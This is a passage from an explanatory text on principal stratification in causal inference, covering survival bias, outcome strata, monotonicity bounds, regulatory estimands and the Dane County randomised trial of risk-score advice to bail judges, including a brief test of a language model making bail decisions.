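A third of treated survivors are always-survivors, patients who survive with or without treatment, and the treatment saved the other two-thirds. The average quality of life among treated survivors is therefore 900/3 + 2 × 600/3 = 700. Half of untreated survivors are always-survivors, and treatment would have killed the other half. The average among untreated survivors is 750. Comparing these averages would make the treatment appear to lower quality of life by 50, even though it raises quality of life by 200 for always-survivors.

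Researchers focus on the always-survivors because only they would have a quality of life under both options. Researchers could instead give dead patients a score of zero and compare everyone, but they would have to decide how much worse death is than a poor quality of life. Rubin points out that a frail 90-year-old and an Olympic athlete might disagree about this. The same problem arises with the exam results of pupils who might drop out and the wages of people who might be unemployed.

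Nobody can pick out the always-survivors from the trial's results. A treated survivor may have been saved by the treatment, and an untreated survivor might have died if treated. In Rubin's example, the results alone are consistent with an average effect on always-survivors of anywhere from −200 to 200. Assuming that the treatment never kills anyone narrows the range to between −150 and 0. But the treatment kills a fifth of the patients in this example, so the assumption is false and the narrower range excludes the true effect of 200.

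Information collected before treatment can help more. If patients in the four strata had clearly different qualities of life before treatment, researchers could tell the strata apart and compare treated and untreated patients within each. Real measurements are rarely that informative, but in the sclerosis trial, lung capacity at the start and the speed of its decline predicted both survival and later lung capacity.

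Researchers can also use the shape of the data to look for the always-survivors. If quality of life follows a bell curve within each stratum, the scores of treated survivors will form one cluster around 600 and another around 900. But the two clusters of untreated survivors are the same size, so researchers cannot tell from Rubin's data which one contains the always-survivors, and the effect could be 100 or 200. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that conclusions based on such bell-curve models can be quite fragile.

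### Four strata for a single outcome

Principal strata can also be based on the outcome the decision is meant to change. With a yes-or-no outcome and two options, there are four strata.

| Stratum | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | None |
| Always | 1 | 1 | None |
| Preventable | 1 | 0 | Prevents the bad outcome |
| Caused | 0 | 1 | Causes the bad outcome |

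The ten hospital patients include four never cases (patients 7 to 10), three always cases (3, 4 and 6), three preventable cases (1, 2 and 5) and no caused cases. In the bail setting, a caused case is an arrestee who would commit a new crime only if detained.

For never and always cases, the decision would not change the outcome used to define the strata, but it could change other outcomes. An arrestee who would commit no crime either way can still lose a job or a home while in jail. A patient who would die within a year either way might live four months longer with treatment, or be in more pain. Changing the outcome from "dies within a year" to "dies within a month" could also put the same patient in a different stratum.

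We can define these groups, but we can't tell who is in them. Each person's record shows only one potential outcome, so the person could belong to either of two strata.

| Decision | Recorded outcome | Possible strata |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene (D = 1) | Bad (Y = 1) | Always or caused |
| Intervene (D = 1) | Good (Y = 0) | Never or preventable |
| Baseline (D = 0) | Bad (Y = 1) | Always or preventable |
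| Baseline (D = 0) | Good (Y = 0) | Never or caused |

Every row contains one stratum that the decision affects and one that it does not. So you cannot tell from one person's decision and outcome that the decision made no difference, however detailed the records are.

### How many people are unaffected?

Imai and Jiang constructed an example of 500 arrestees, Group A, in which they specified everyone's stratum. (They compare it with a second group to define a standard of fairness.)

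| Stratum | Detained | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Caused | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Preventable | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Never | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 500 |

The decision makes no difference to the 150 always cases and 150 never cases, who make up 60 per cent of the group. A court would see only that 150 of the 250 detained arrestees (60 per cent) committed a new crime, compared with 100 of the 250 released (40 per cent). Detention looks harmful because the judge detained most of the always cases and released most of the never cases.

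If the judge released everyone, the always and preventable cases would offend, giving a baseline rate of (150 + 140)/500 = 58 per cent. If the judge detained everyone, the always and caused cases would offend, and the rate would be (150 + 60)/500 = 42 per cent. Even if a very large randomised trial established both rates exactly, they wouldn't determine how many people are in each stratum.

Let a be the share of always cases. Since always and preventable cases together make up 58 per cent, the preventable share is 0.58 − a. Always and caused cases make up 42 per cent, so the caused share is 0.42 − a. The remaining people are never cases:

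1 − a − (0.58 − a) − (0.42 − a) = a

The never share equals the always share here because the two rates add up to 100 per cent, so the unaffected share is 2a. No share can be negative, so a must lie between 0 and 0.42, and the unaffected share between 0 and 84 per cent.

| Stratum | Fewest unaffected | Truth | Most unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0% | 30% | 42% |
| Never | 0% | 30% | 42% |
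| Preventable | 58% | 28% | 16% |
| Caused | 42% | 12% | 0% |
| Total unaffected | 0% | 60% | 84% |

All three columns would produce the same trial results. Running a larger trial would not help, since the calculation already treats both rates as known exactly. For any baseline rate p₀ and any rate under intervention p₁, the same reasoning gives

|1 − p₀ − p₁| ≤ unaffected share ≤ 1 − |p₀ − p₁|

The range is narrow when the bad outcome is rare under both options. If 3 per cent of people would have it without the intervention and 1 per cent with it, at least 96 per cent are unaffected.

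Monotonicity, the assumption that the intervention never causes the bad outcome, gives a single figure for the unaffected share. With no caused cases, 0.42 − a = 0, so a = 0.42 and the unaffected share is 84 per cent. When the intervention helps on average, this is always the largest unaffected share that the two rates allow, because the average effect then consists only of prevented cases, with no caused cases to offset them. In Group A, monotonicity overstates the unaffected share by 24 percentage points and misses all 60 people whom detention would lead to offend.

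An analyst who doubts monotonicity can try out weaker assumptions. Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, measure how closely a person's two potential values go together with an odds ratio, which for the four outcome strata is

θ = (always share × never share) / (preventable share × caused share)

A value of 1 means that knowing whether someone would offend if released tells us nothing about whether they would offend if detained. Monotonicity corresponds to an infinite θ. We can calculate the unaffected share in Group A for several values:

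| Assumed θ | Unaffected share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 2.7 (the true value) | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| Infinite | 84% |

A value of θ below 1 would mean that people who would offend if released are less likely than others to offend if detained. This seems unlikely for most kinds of crime, so an analyst might reasonably report a range of 49 to 84 per cent. That range would depend on a judgement about arrestees, because the trial provides no evidence about θ.

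### Principal scores

If monotonicity does hold, analysts can estimate how likely a person is to belong to each stratum. These probabilities are called principal scores. Let m₀(X) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 0, X) and m₁(X) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, X). Under unconfoundedness, these are the risks that people with characteristics X would face without and with the intervention. The scores are then

Pr(always | X) = m₁(X)

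Pr(preventable | X) = m₀(X) − m₁(X)

Pr(never | X) = 1 − m₀(X)

Anyone who has the bad outcome despite the intervention must be an always case, since the intervention cannot have caused it. Anyone who avoids the bad outcome without the intervention must be a never case. Everyone else is a preventable case.

Suppose a court sees 100 lower-risk and 100 higher-risk arrestees, and monotonicity holds.

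| | Lower-risk | Higher-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend if released | 30 | 80 |
| Would offend if detained | 20 | 40 |
| Never cases | 70 | 20 |
| Preventable cases | 10 | 40 |
| Always cases | 20 | 40 |

A rule that detained all the higher-risk arrestees and released the others would detain 40 of the 50 preventable cases. It would also detain 20 of the 90 never cases and 40 of the 60 always cases, and detaining those people would prevent no crimes. Imai and Jiang give a general formula for such calculations, which weights each person by their principal score. The court can learn that its rule would needlessly detain about 60 people, but it cannot identify them. All 100 higher-risk arrestees have the same scores, including a 40 per cent chance of being a preventable case.

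### Checking monotonicity and narrowing the range

The formula for preventable cases gives a probability, which cannot be negative, so m₀(X) must be at least as large as m₁(X) for every kind of person. Data can contradict this condition. If the intervention raises the average risk in any group, it must cause the bad outcome for somebody in that group. Passing the check does not rule out such cases. Group A passes it overall, since 58 is more than 42, although 12 per cent of its members are caused cases. Ding and Lu also note that data can refute monotonicity when the average effect has the wrong sign but cannot confirm it.

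Looking at smaller groups makes the check more demanding. Imagine that half of Group A have jobs and that a trial gives these results:

| | Employed | Unemployed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would offend if released | 30% | 86% | 58% |
| Would offend if detained | 40% | 44% | 42% |
| Possible unaffected share | 30–90% | 30–58% | 30–74% |

Detention raises the rate by 10 percentage points among employed arrestees, so at least 25 of these 250 people are caused cases. Monotonicity is therefore false, which could not be seen from the overall rates. Applying the formula for the unaffected share to each half and averaging the results narrows the range from 0–84 per cent to 30–74 per cent.

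The same reasoning gives limits on the share of caused cases, which *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) calls the treatment harm rate. Information about employment narrows the possible range from 0–42 per cent to 5–27 per cent. The paper shows that dividing people into two groups is enough to get the best lower or upper limit that their recorded characteristics allow. For the lower limit, one group should contain everyone whose characteristics imply that the intervention raises their risk.

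Finding that group requires good estimates of how effects vary, which are hard to get even from large experiments. With many small groups, some will show a harmful effect by chance. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) warns that adjusting for irrelevant characteristics can widen the limits, and suggests calculating them with and without the adjustment and keeping the overlap. Outside a randomised trial, a harmful effect in one group could also mean that unconfoundedness does not hold.

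### Estimating another outcome within a stratum

Analysts sometimes want to know how treatment affects another outcome within one stratum, such as quality of life among always-survivors. Monotonicity alone is not enough to determine this effect. An invented trial of a treatment that never kills anyone shows why. The figures are for 100 mild and 100 severe patients.

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
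| Survivors if all are treated | 90 | 60 |
| Survivors if none are treated | 90 | 20 |
| Average quality of life of treated survivors | 80 | 50 |
| Average quality of life of untreated survivors | 75 | 45 |

Treating everyone would leave 150 survivors with an average score of 68, and treating nobody would leave 110 with an average of 69.5. The treatment seems slightly harmful because it saves 40 severe patients, who then bring down the average.

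Under monotonicity, all 110 untreated survivors are always-survivors. The 60 treated survivors with severe disease include 20 always-survivors and 40 people whom the treatment saved, and the trial reports only their combined average of 50. An assumption called principal ignorability fills this gap. It holds that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcome under treatment whether they are always-survivors or were saved. (The general version makes a similar assumption about untreated patients.) Each severe treated survivor then counts as 20/60 of an always-survivor, and the always-survivors' average under treatment is

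(90 × 80 + 20 × 50)/110 = 74.5

The treatment therefore improves the quality of life of always-survivors by 5 points. Ding and Lu set out the theory behind these weights. Researchers can calculate the weights before they look at the final outcome, which prevents them from choosing a model because it gives a result they like.

*Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* (2026) notes that the recorded characteristics must account for every difference in average outcomes between the strata. This is a strong assumption, because a patient whom only the treatment could save was probably frailer than one who would have lived anyway, even if both have "severe" on their charts. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) points out that the data generally cannot test the assumption, so researchers may never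 notice that it has failed.

Chen, Harhay and Li therefore calculate limits that depend on how different the strata could be. If the average quality of life of one kind of severe survivor is at most 1.2 times that of the other, the gain for always-survivors in the invented trial lies between about 4 and 6 points. A difference of this size would not overturn the conclusion that treatment helps them. The method also gives how large a hidden difference would reduce an estimated effect to zero.

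Once we know how large the strata of never, always, preventable and caused cases are, principal ignorability helps us estimate effects on a second outcome, such as how detention affects the employment of people who would never offend. It cannot replace monotonicity when we want to count the cases in each stratum.

### Pearl's objections

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal diagrams, questioned how researchers were using these groups. In *Principal Stratification* (2011), he accepts using them to classify people by how they respond and to approximate effects on a whole population. He also accepts studying a particular stratum when it is of interest in itself, for example when death cuts off outcomes. But he rejects treating principal strata as a general framework that determines which questions researchers may ask.

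Pearl's main example is the direct effect of a cause, the part that does not pass through some intermediate step. A grandfather's income might affect a child's education by paying for the father's schooling, or in other ways, such as by paying the child's tuition. A researcher may want to know how much the income would matter if the father's schooling stayed the same. With principal stratification, the researcher can answer this only for families in which the grandfather's income did not affect the father's schooling. This leaves out every family in which the income worked through both routes, although the question was about them too.

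Pearl also discusses surrogates, early measurements that stand in for an outcome that takes years to observe. Frangakis and Rubin required that treatment affect the outcome if and only if it affects the surrogate. Pearl objects that this describes what happened in one study, while the purpose of a surrogate is to predict effects in later studies where conditions have changed. Meeting the requirement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a measurement to predict those effects well.

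Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*, defend some uses of principal stratification in vaccine research. A vaccine may fail to prevent an infection but make it milder. If the vaccine prevents some infections, comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people who were infected would be misleading, so researchers look at people who would become infected either way. Gilbert and colleagues argue that certain effects of this kind are of scientific interest. They agree with Pearl that a stratum-based measure of surrogates is not of ultimate interest, because it applies only to one trial, but they consider it useful for choosing which immune responses to measure in early vaccine trials.

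Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, go further than Pearl. The title refers to a joke about a mathematician stranded on an island with tinned food, who opens the tins by imagining a can opener. They object that researchers similarly imagine a characteristic, the principal stratum, that may not correspond to anything real. They accept strata only if something that could in principle be measured before treatment fully determines how a person would respond to each option. An economist might believe this about perfectly rational people with known preferences, but a psychologist would object that people often say they will do one thing and then do another.

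This objection also applies to the four outcome strata, since they treat people as fixed types. If chance events after release help determine whether an arrestee offends, the 60 per cent unaffected share depends on an assumption about how chance would have played out under both decisions. Pearl's own criticism is weaker here, because "how many people would this decision affect?" is already a question about strata.

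Dawid and Didelez also point out that nobody can identify always-survivors when choosing a treatment. A doctor has to decide using the patient's recorded characteristics, so an estimated effect on always-survivors may be of little use. In his paper on death, Rubin suggests that the estimate still has a limited use. A patient who is healthier than most in the trial might suspect that they belong to a stratum that does well, and could ask why some of the patients who died under treatment would otherwise have lived.

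### Principal strata in drug regulation

Drug regulators now recognise principal strata as one way to define what a trial should measure. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for testing medicines, completed E9(R1), an addendum to its statistical guidance. The council asks researchers to define the exact effect they want to estimate, called the estimand, including how they will handle "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment begins that change what the outcome means or prevent it from existing, such as stopping a drug early or dying. The addendum lists five strategies for handling them. Four correspond to the four kinds of risk in the Dutch dialysis study, and the fifth is to study a principal stratum.

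*Handling rescue therapy in myasthenia gravis clinical trials* discusses trials in a disease that causes muscle weakness. Some patients get so much worse during a trial that they need an additional "rescue" treatment, which makes the trial drug's effect hard to measure. The principal stratum strategy usually estimates that effect among patients who would not need rescue on either the drug or the comparison treatment. If a patient in the comparison group does not need rescue, researchers still cannot tell whether that patient would have needed it on the drug. They have to predict who belongs to the stratum, which they would not have to do for an ordinary subgroup such as patients over 60, so the result depends on how accurate the prediction model is.

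The strategy also changes whom the result is about. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* considers trials of online therapy, in which many participants drop out. Researchers could estimate the effect among people who would complete whichever treatment they were given. This might show which treatment has longer-lasting benefits for them, but not the effect for everyone who entered the trial. A health service deciding whether to offer the therapy would also need to know about the people who drop out.

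Statisticians still disagree about how often the strategy is worthwhile. At a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen criticised its use for people who would catch HIV with or without a vaccine: "You have no idea who those individuals are." No one can identify them in the next population to receive the vaccine either. He was less worried about compliers in trials where the comparison group cannot get the treatment, because reasonable assumptions are then enough to estimate the effect on them. Devan Mehrotra replied that, before seeing the results of a major HIV vaccine trial, his team had chosen a principal stratum for its main analysis. The vaccine was not considered very likely to prevent infection, so it was important to know its effect on people who became infected anyway.

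*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the stratum may be very small or even empty, and that studying it requires some assumptions about how one person would respond under two treatments at once, which no experiment could disprove. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* favors estimating how the decision to treat affects the whole population over time. In a trial of a treatment for a fatal disease, researchers could report the share of all patients in each group who are still alive after each year, without having to determine who would have survived either way.

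## Testing whether advice improves decisions: the Dane County bail trial

A forecast can be accurate without improving decisions. A judge may ignore it, already know what it contains, or follow it in the wrong cases. To find out whether a forecast helps, researchers can show it to the decision-maker in randomly chosen cases and compare the decisions made with and without it. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, did this with bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. As far as they know, this was the first real-world randomised trial of how computerised risk scores affect judges' decisions.

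### How the trial worked

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a judge holds a short hearing and sets either a signature bond or cash bail as the condition of release. An arrestee given a signature bond signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing, while one given cash bail must deposit money before going free. D = 0 denotes a signature bond and D = 1 denotes cash bail, so Y(0) is what the arrestee would do on a signature bond.

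The forecasts came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which covers three outcomes: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses the arrestee's age and nine facts about their criminal history, but not race or sex. It scores each of the first two risks from 1 to 6 and gives a yes-or-no flag for the third.

The scores can be worked out by hand from a points table that Ben-Michael and colleagues reproduce. A 25-year-old with a pending charge, one earlier misdemeanour conviction, no earlier jail sentence and one missed court date in the past two years gets 4 points on the scale for missing court and 5 on the scale for new crime, which both convert to a score of 4. A 22-year-old with the same record gets 2 more points for new crime, which raises that score to 5. A second formula combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources,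 to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the last digit was even. Prosecutors didn't know which number was coming next, so they couldn't control whether a case got a printout. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added information about the arrestee's job, family or time in the area.

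The early analyses cover 1,891 people whose first hearing fell in the first year of the trial. They count one hearing per person and follow each case for 12 months.

### What average decisions leave out

The judge set cash bail in 25.2 per cent of these cases without the printout and 25.6 per cent with it, so the advice hardly changed how many people got cash bail. It did change who got it, because the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases with the printout and 69.9 per cent without.

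This could be an improvement or the opposite. In an invented court, 100 arrestees consist of 70 never cases, 10 always cases, and 20 preventable cases, who would commit a new crime only if given a signature bond. The table shows how many in each stratum get cash bail.

| | Never | Preventable | Always | Total with cash bail | New crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 15 | 6 | 4 | 25 | 24 |
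| Advice A | 10 | 11 | 4 | 25 | 19 |
| Advice B | 10 | 6 | 9 | 25 | 24 |

The judge sets bail for 25 people in every row. With advice A, the judge sets bail for five more people whom bail stops from offending and five fewer who were no danger. With advice B, the judge doesn't set bail for those same five harmless people, but instead sets it for five more always cases, who would offend with or without bail.

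Counting new crimes shows the benefit of advice A but makes advice B appear to have no effect. In a real court the total number of bail decisions can change too, so a fall in crime might mean only that the judge had become harsher with everybody. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know how the advice changed decisions about each kind of person.

### Effects of advice within each stratum

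Imai and colleagues define the effect of advice within each stratum. Let Z = 1 if the judge sees the advice and Z = 0 if not, and let D(1) and D(0) be the decisions the judge would make in each case. The effect on never cases is

Pr(D(1) = 1 | never) − Pr(D(0) = 1 | never)

and the other two effects have the same form. Good advice should make cash bail more common among preventable cases and less common among never cases. For always cases, the best direction depends on what it costs society to hold them.

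The method starts from three assumptions:

- Randomisation makes the two groups of cases alike on average.
- The advice affects an arrestee's behaviour only through the bail decision. This is plausible because arrestees probably don't know or care whether the judge saw a printout. It could fail if the advice also changed other conditions of release, such as monitoring, which the analysis leaves out.
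- Monotonicity holds, so cash bail never causes the bad outcome.

Under these assumptions, the three effects are

preventable: [Pr(Y = 1 | Z = 0) − Pr(Y = 1 | Z = 1)] / Pr(preventable)

always: [Pr(D = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 1) − Pr(D = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 0)] / Pr(always)

never: [Pr(D = 0, Y = 0 | Z = 0) − Pr(D = 0, Y = 0 | Z = 1)] / Pr(never)

The first formula works because only preventable cases change their behaviour when the decision changes. If total crime falls, the judge must have set cash bail for more of them. The other two formulas use the same reasoning as principal scores, because only always cases offend despite cash bail and only never cases avoid offending on a signature bond.

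The trial provides the numerator of each formula but not the denominator, which is the size of the stratum. Because that size is positive, the numerator gives the direction of each effect. For advice A, crime falls from 24 to 19 per cent, so bail becomes more common among preventable cases. The share of people who get a signature bond and commit no crime rises from 55 to 60 per cent, so bail becomes less common among never cases.

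The records also limit the possible size of each effect. With advice A, 60 of the 100 arrestees committed no crime on a signature bond, so never cases make up at least 60 per cent. Without advice, 24 people offended, and under monotonicity all of them would offend on a signature bond, so never cases make up at most 76 per cent. The effect on never cases therefore lies between −8.3 and −6.6 percentage points, close to the true value of −5/70, or −7.1. The limits for preventable cases are much wider, from 14 to 100 points, because the records give little information about how many there are. The true effect on them is 5/20, or 25 points.

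To get a single estimate, Imai and colleagues also assume that the judge's decision is unconfounded. They can then weight the cases by their principal scores and compare how often the judge set cash bail with and without advice. Randomly assigning the advice does not guarantee unconfoundedness, because the judge still chooses who gets cash bail. The data do not include employment, so the assumption would fail if the judge was more lenient with people who had jobs and those people were also less likely to offend.

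### Early results by sex and race

For these estimates, Imai and colleagues divided cash bail into amounts up to $1,000 and larger amounts. This splits the preventable cases into people who would need only the smaller amount and people who would need the larger one. For missing court, they estimated that 67 per cent of arrestees were never cases, 6 per cent needed only the smaller bail, 7 per cent needed the larger bail and 20 per cent were always cases. For violent crime, more than 90 per cent were never cases.

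When the outcome was missing court or new crime, the advice had little overall effect on the judge's decisions in any stratum. For women, it appeared to make signature bonds more common in every stratum, which suggests that it did not help the judge tell dangerous women from harmless ones. For men, when the outcome was violent crime, the advice appeared to make the judge harsher with preventable and always cases while leaving never cases about the same, which is closer to what a risk score is supposed to do.

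The judge already set cash bail more often for men than for women in the same stratum, and the advice appeared to widen this gap. The increase was statistically significant for violent crime among preventable and always cases. The advice did not significantly change the gap in the judge's decisions between white and non-white men in the same stratum.

The evidence for the findings about sex is weak. Only 400 of the 1,891 arrestees were women, and very few of them committed a violent crime. The researchers also examined three outcomes, several strata and groups defined by sex, race and age, so some apparent effects were likely to arise by chance. They describe the results as preliminary.

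To test how much their results depended on unconfoundedness, Imai and colleagues modelled the judge's severity and the arrestee's risk together, with a correlation, ρ, between the parts of each that the recorded characteristics do not explain. Unconfoundedness means ρ = 0. A positive ρ means that the judge tends to be harsher with people who are riskier than their records suggest. The results were largely similar when ρ was set to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, though the estimates for women became very uncertain. This is reassuring only if the true value of ρ is within that range, which cannot be determined from the data.

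### Can cash bail cause crime?

Monotonicity would be easier to defend if cash bail always meant jail, because people in jail can't easily commit a crime or miss court. But people who pay their bail go free, while some people with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. Imai and colleagues argue that a larger bail should make jail more likely, and crime therefore less likely, but acknowledge that the strain of raising the money might lead some arrestees to offend.

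Jail could have a similar effect on people who cannot pay bail at first. Someone jailed for two weeks might lose their job and steal after getting out, even though they would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond. This person is a caused case, which monotonicity rules out.

A few such cases could make the first method's estimate wrong. Suppose that advice leads the judge to set bail in five more preventable cases and five more caused cases. This prevents five crimes and causes five others, so total crime stays the same. The formula for preventable cases then gives an effect of zero, even though the advice changed the judge's decision in five of them.

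The trial data provide only a weak check on monotonicity. If it holds, the share of cases that end in both cash bail and a new crime in one trial group cannot exceed the total share with a new crime in the other. In the early data, the first figure was about 6 per cent and the second about 27 per cent. With a gap this wide, the check could miss many cases in which cash bail caused a new crime. Checking smaller groups would be a stricter test, but it would depend on unconfoundedness because the trial did not randomise bail.

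### Comparing error rates without knowing them

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid both monotonicity and unconfoundedness of the judge's decision by using only Y(0). They count two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then offends, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. Both are shares of all cases:

FN(z) = Pr(Y(0) = 1, D(z) = 0)

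FP(z) = Pr(Y(0) = 0, D(z) = 1)

where z is 1 with advice and 0 without. The court can count the false negatives, because it sees what people do on signature bonds. It cannot count the false positives, because nobody knows what a person with cash bail would have done on a signature bond. The total error rate is therefore unknown in both groups, but the difference between the groups is not.

The argument uses a third quantity, the true negatives, TN(z) = Pr(Y(0) = 0, D(z) = 0). These are people who get a signature bond and commit no crime, and the court can count them. Everyone who would be harmless on a signature bond gets either a signature bond or cash bail, so

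TN(z) + FP(z) = Pr(Y(0) = 0)

Randomisation makes the right-hand side the same in both groups, apart from chance. It follows that

TN(1) + FP(1) = TN(0) + FP(0)

FP(1) − FP(0) = TN(0) − TN(1)

The court can observe both terms on the right of the last line. If the judge gives signature bonds to five more harmless people, then five fewer harmless people must be getting cash bail. (The 2025 journal article prints this line with the sign reversed, but its final formula is correct.)

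In the invented court, true negatives rise from 55 to 60 with advice A, so false positives fall by five. The number of false positives could be from 5 to 25 without advice and from 0 to 20 with it, but the difference is always five. False negatives fall from 20 to 15, so the total error rate falls by 10 percentage points.

The two kinds of error need not count equally. If a false positive is ℓ times as bad as a false negative, the change in expected loss is

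[FN(1) − FN(0)] + ℓ · [TN(0) − TN(1)]

To calculate the change in loss, an analyst can give each case a score: 1 for a signature bond followed by a crime, −ℓ for a signature bond with no crime, and 0 for cash bail. The change in loss is the difference in average score between the two groups. This requires only that the advice is assigned at random, or as good as random given the recorded characteristics, and that it affects the arrestee only through the judge's decision.

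### The judge, the score and a language model

The same approach can compare the judge's decisions with decisions based on the score alone, although no case in the trial was decided that way. When the judge follows the recommendation, both decisions have the same errors, so any difference in errors comes from cases where they disagree. If the recommendation was cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the court saw what the arrestee did. If the recommendation was a signature bond and the judge chose cash bail, Y(0) is missing. This happened in 9.4 per cent of cases without advice and 7.4 per cent with it. Trying every possible outcome for these people gives a range for the difference in errors, and combining the two halves of the trial narrows that range.

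Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the estimates for new crime, which the table shows in percentage points. Each upper limit for total errors is the sum of the upper limits for the two kinds of error.

| Comparison | False negatives | False positives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with advice, compared with judge alone | +1.8 | +2.4 | +4.2 |
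| Score alone, compared with judge alone | −4.0 to +2.0 | +6.7 to +12.7 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| Score alone, compared with judge with advice | −5.8 to +0.2 | +4.2 to +10.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

The advice increased the judge's error rate by an estimated 4.2 percentage points, but the change was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to 11 points, so the data are compatible with a small decrease in errors or a considerable increase. Results for missing court and violent crime were not significant either.

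Following the score alone would have meant cash bail for more people who did not need it. Whether this makes the score worse than the judge overall depends on ℓ. In their 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge alone was better for new crime only if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. The threshold was 1.63 for missing court and 0.35 for violent crime. They never found clear evidence in favour of the score, even when they treated a false positive as a hundred times less serious than a false negative. Under stronger assumptions, Imai and colleagues had similarly found that the judge's decisions did better than the recommendations unless a new offence was much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

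The method can evaluate any rule that produces a recommendation from the recorded facts, including one that did not exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an open-source language model from 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked for a decision with reasons. It produced substantially more false positives than the judge for all three outcomes and in every group by race and sex. The differences in false negatives were generally not significant.

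This evidence comes from one prompt and one model that is now long out of date. The prompt contained an instruction to weigh unnecessary jail against the three risks but did not specify how much each should count, and a different instruction might have made the model more lenient. The model also lacked the police account of the arrest that the judge had read. Researchers could test a current model on the same records without running another trial.

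Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for when the judge should see the PSA. Under the best rule they found, the judge would see it only when the scores for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the flag for violence was on. Compared with never showing it, this rule lowered the estimated error rate by only 1 percentage point.

### Choosing between the two methods

The second method makes fewer assumptions because it addresses a narrower question. In the invented court, advice A and advice B both lead the judge to set bail for five more people who would offend on a signature bond. Both therefore lower the error rate by 10 points, although advice A prevents five crimes and advice B prevents none. The second method counts cash bail for an always case as a correct decision, even though it doesn't prevent the crime. The first method can distinguish the two kinds of advice, but only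 if monotonicity holds.

The second method also treats cash bail for a caused case as an ordinary false positive, no worse than cash bail for someone who would never offend. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on both potential outcomes and that considering only Y(0) is an important limitation. They defend using only Y(0) here partly because the PSA aims to predict what people would do if released on a signature bond.

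An analyst could start with the second method, whose assumptions the trial guarantees if arrestees do not learn about the advice. The analyst could then compare total crime in the two groups. If errors fell but crime did not, the judge might have shifted bail towards people whom it does not affect. The analyst could then use the first method to estimate the extent of this shift under a range of assumptions about what the judge knew.

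### The final results

Both research teams used interim data for their PSA analyses, and Shin warns readers to treat these analyses as illustrations of the methods. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) summarizes the report on the full trial. The report covers cases from the whole trial period, with two years of follow-up.

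The advice moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58 per cent when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But the PSA had no significant effect on new crime, violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness. New crime occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the PSA and 27 per cent without.

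Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, the share who missed court rose only modestly with the score. Averted cases could partly explain why the rise was modest, because people with higher scores got cash bail more often.

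The other explanation is that bail rarely changes what people do. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not with, for example, a low cash bail. If so, averted cases are rare, and the weak relationship between scores and missed court dates does count against the PSA. Even perfect scores could then have helped judges prevent bad outcomes for at most about one arrestee in 20.

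The 5 per cent figure is less certain than the comparison of crime rates. The trial randomised the advice rather than bail, so estimating how people respond to bail requires further assumptions about how the judge chose. The figure also leaves out any cases in which bail caused a crime, so bail may affect more than 5 per cent of arrestees.

Dane County is one court system, and results elsewhere may differ. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studies Travis County, Texas. The average decision and the average outcome, which a court would naturally measure first, can both stay the same even when advice changes how the judge treats individual people, as advice B shows.

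### Decision-makers who learn from the advice

Both methods assume that a printout in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. But the same judge saw the PSA printout in some cases and not in others, and might have learned from it. Suppose a judge makes errors in 30 per cent of cases before the trial. After months of reading printouts, the judge pays more attention to missed court dates and makes errors in 25 per cent of cases, with or without a printout. A comparison of odd and even cases would find no effect, although the advice had reduced the judge's errors by a sixth.

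Imai and colleagues looked for such spillovers by testing whether decisions depended on how many cases had come with a printout on the previous hearing date. They found no sign of this (p = 0.71). In their simulations, however, the test reliably detected only a large effect, one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. Because the test looked back only to the previous hearing date, it could also miss a habit that developed slowly over the year.

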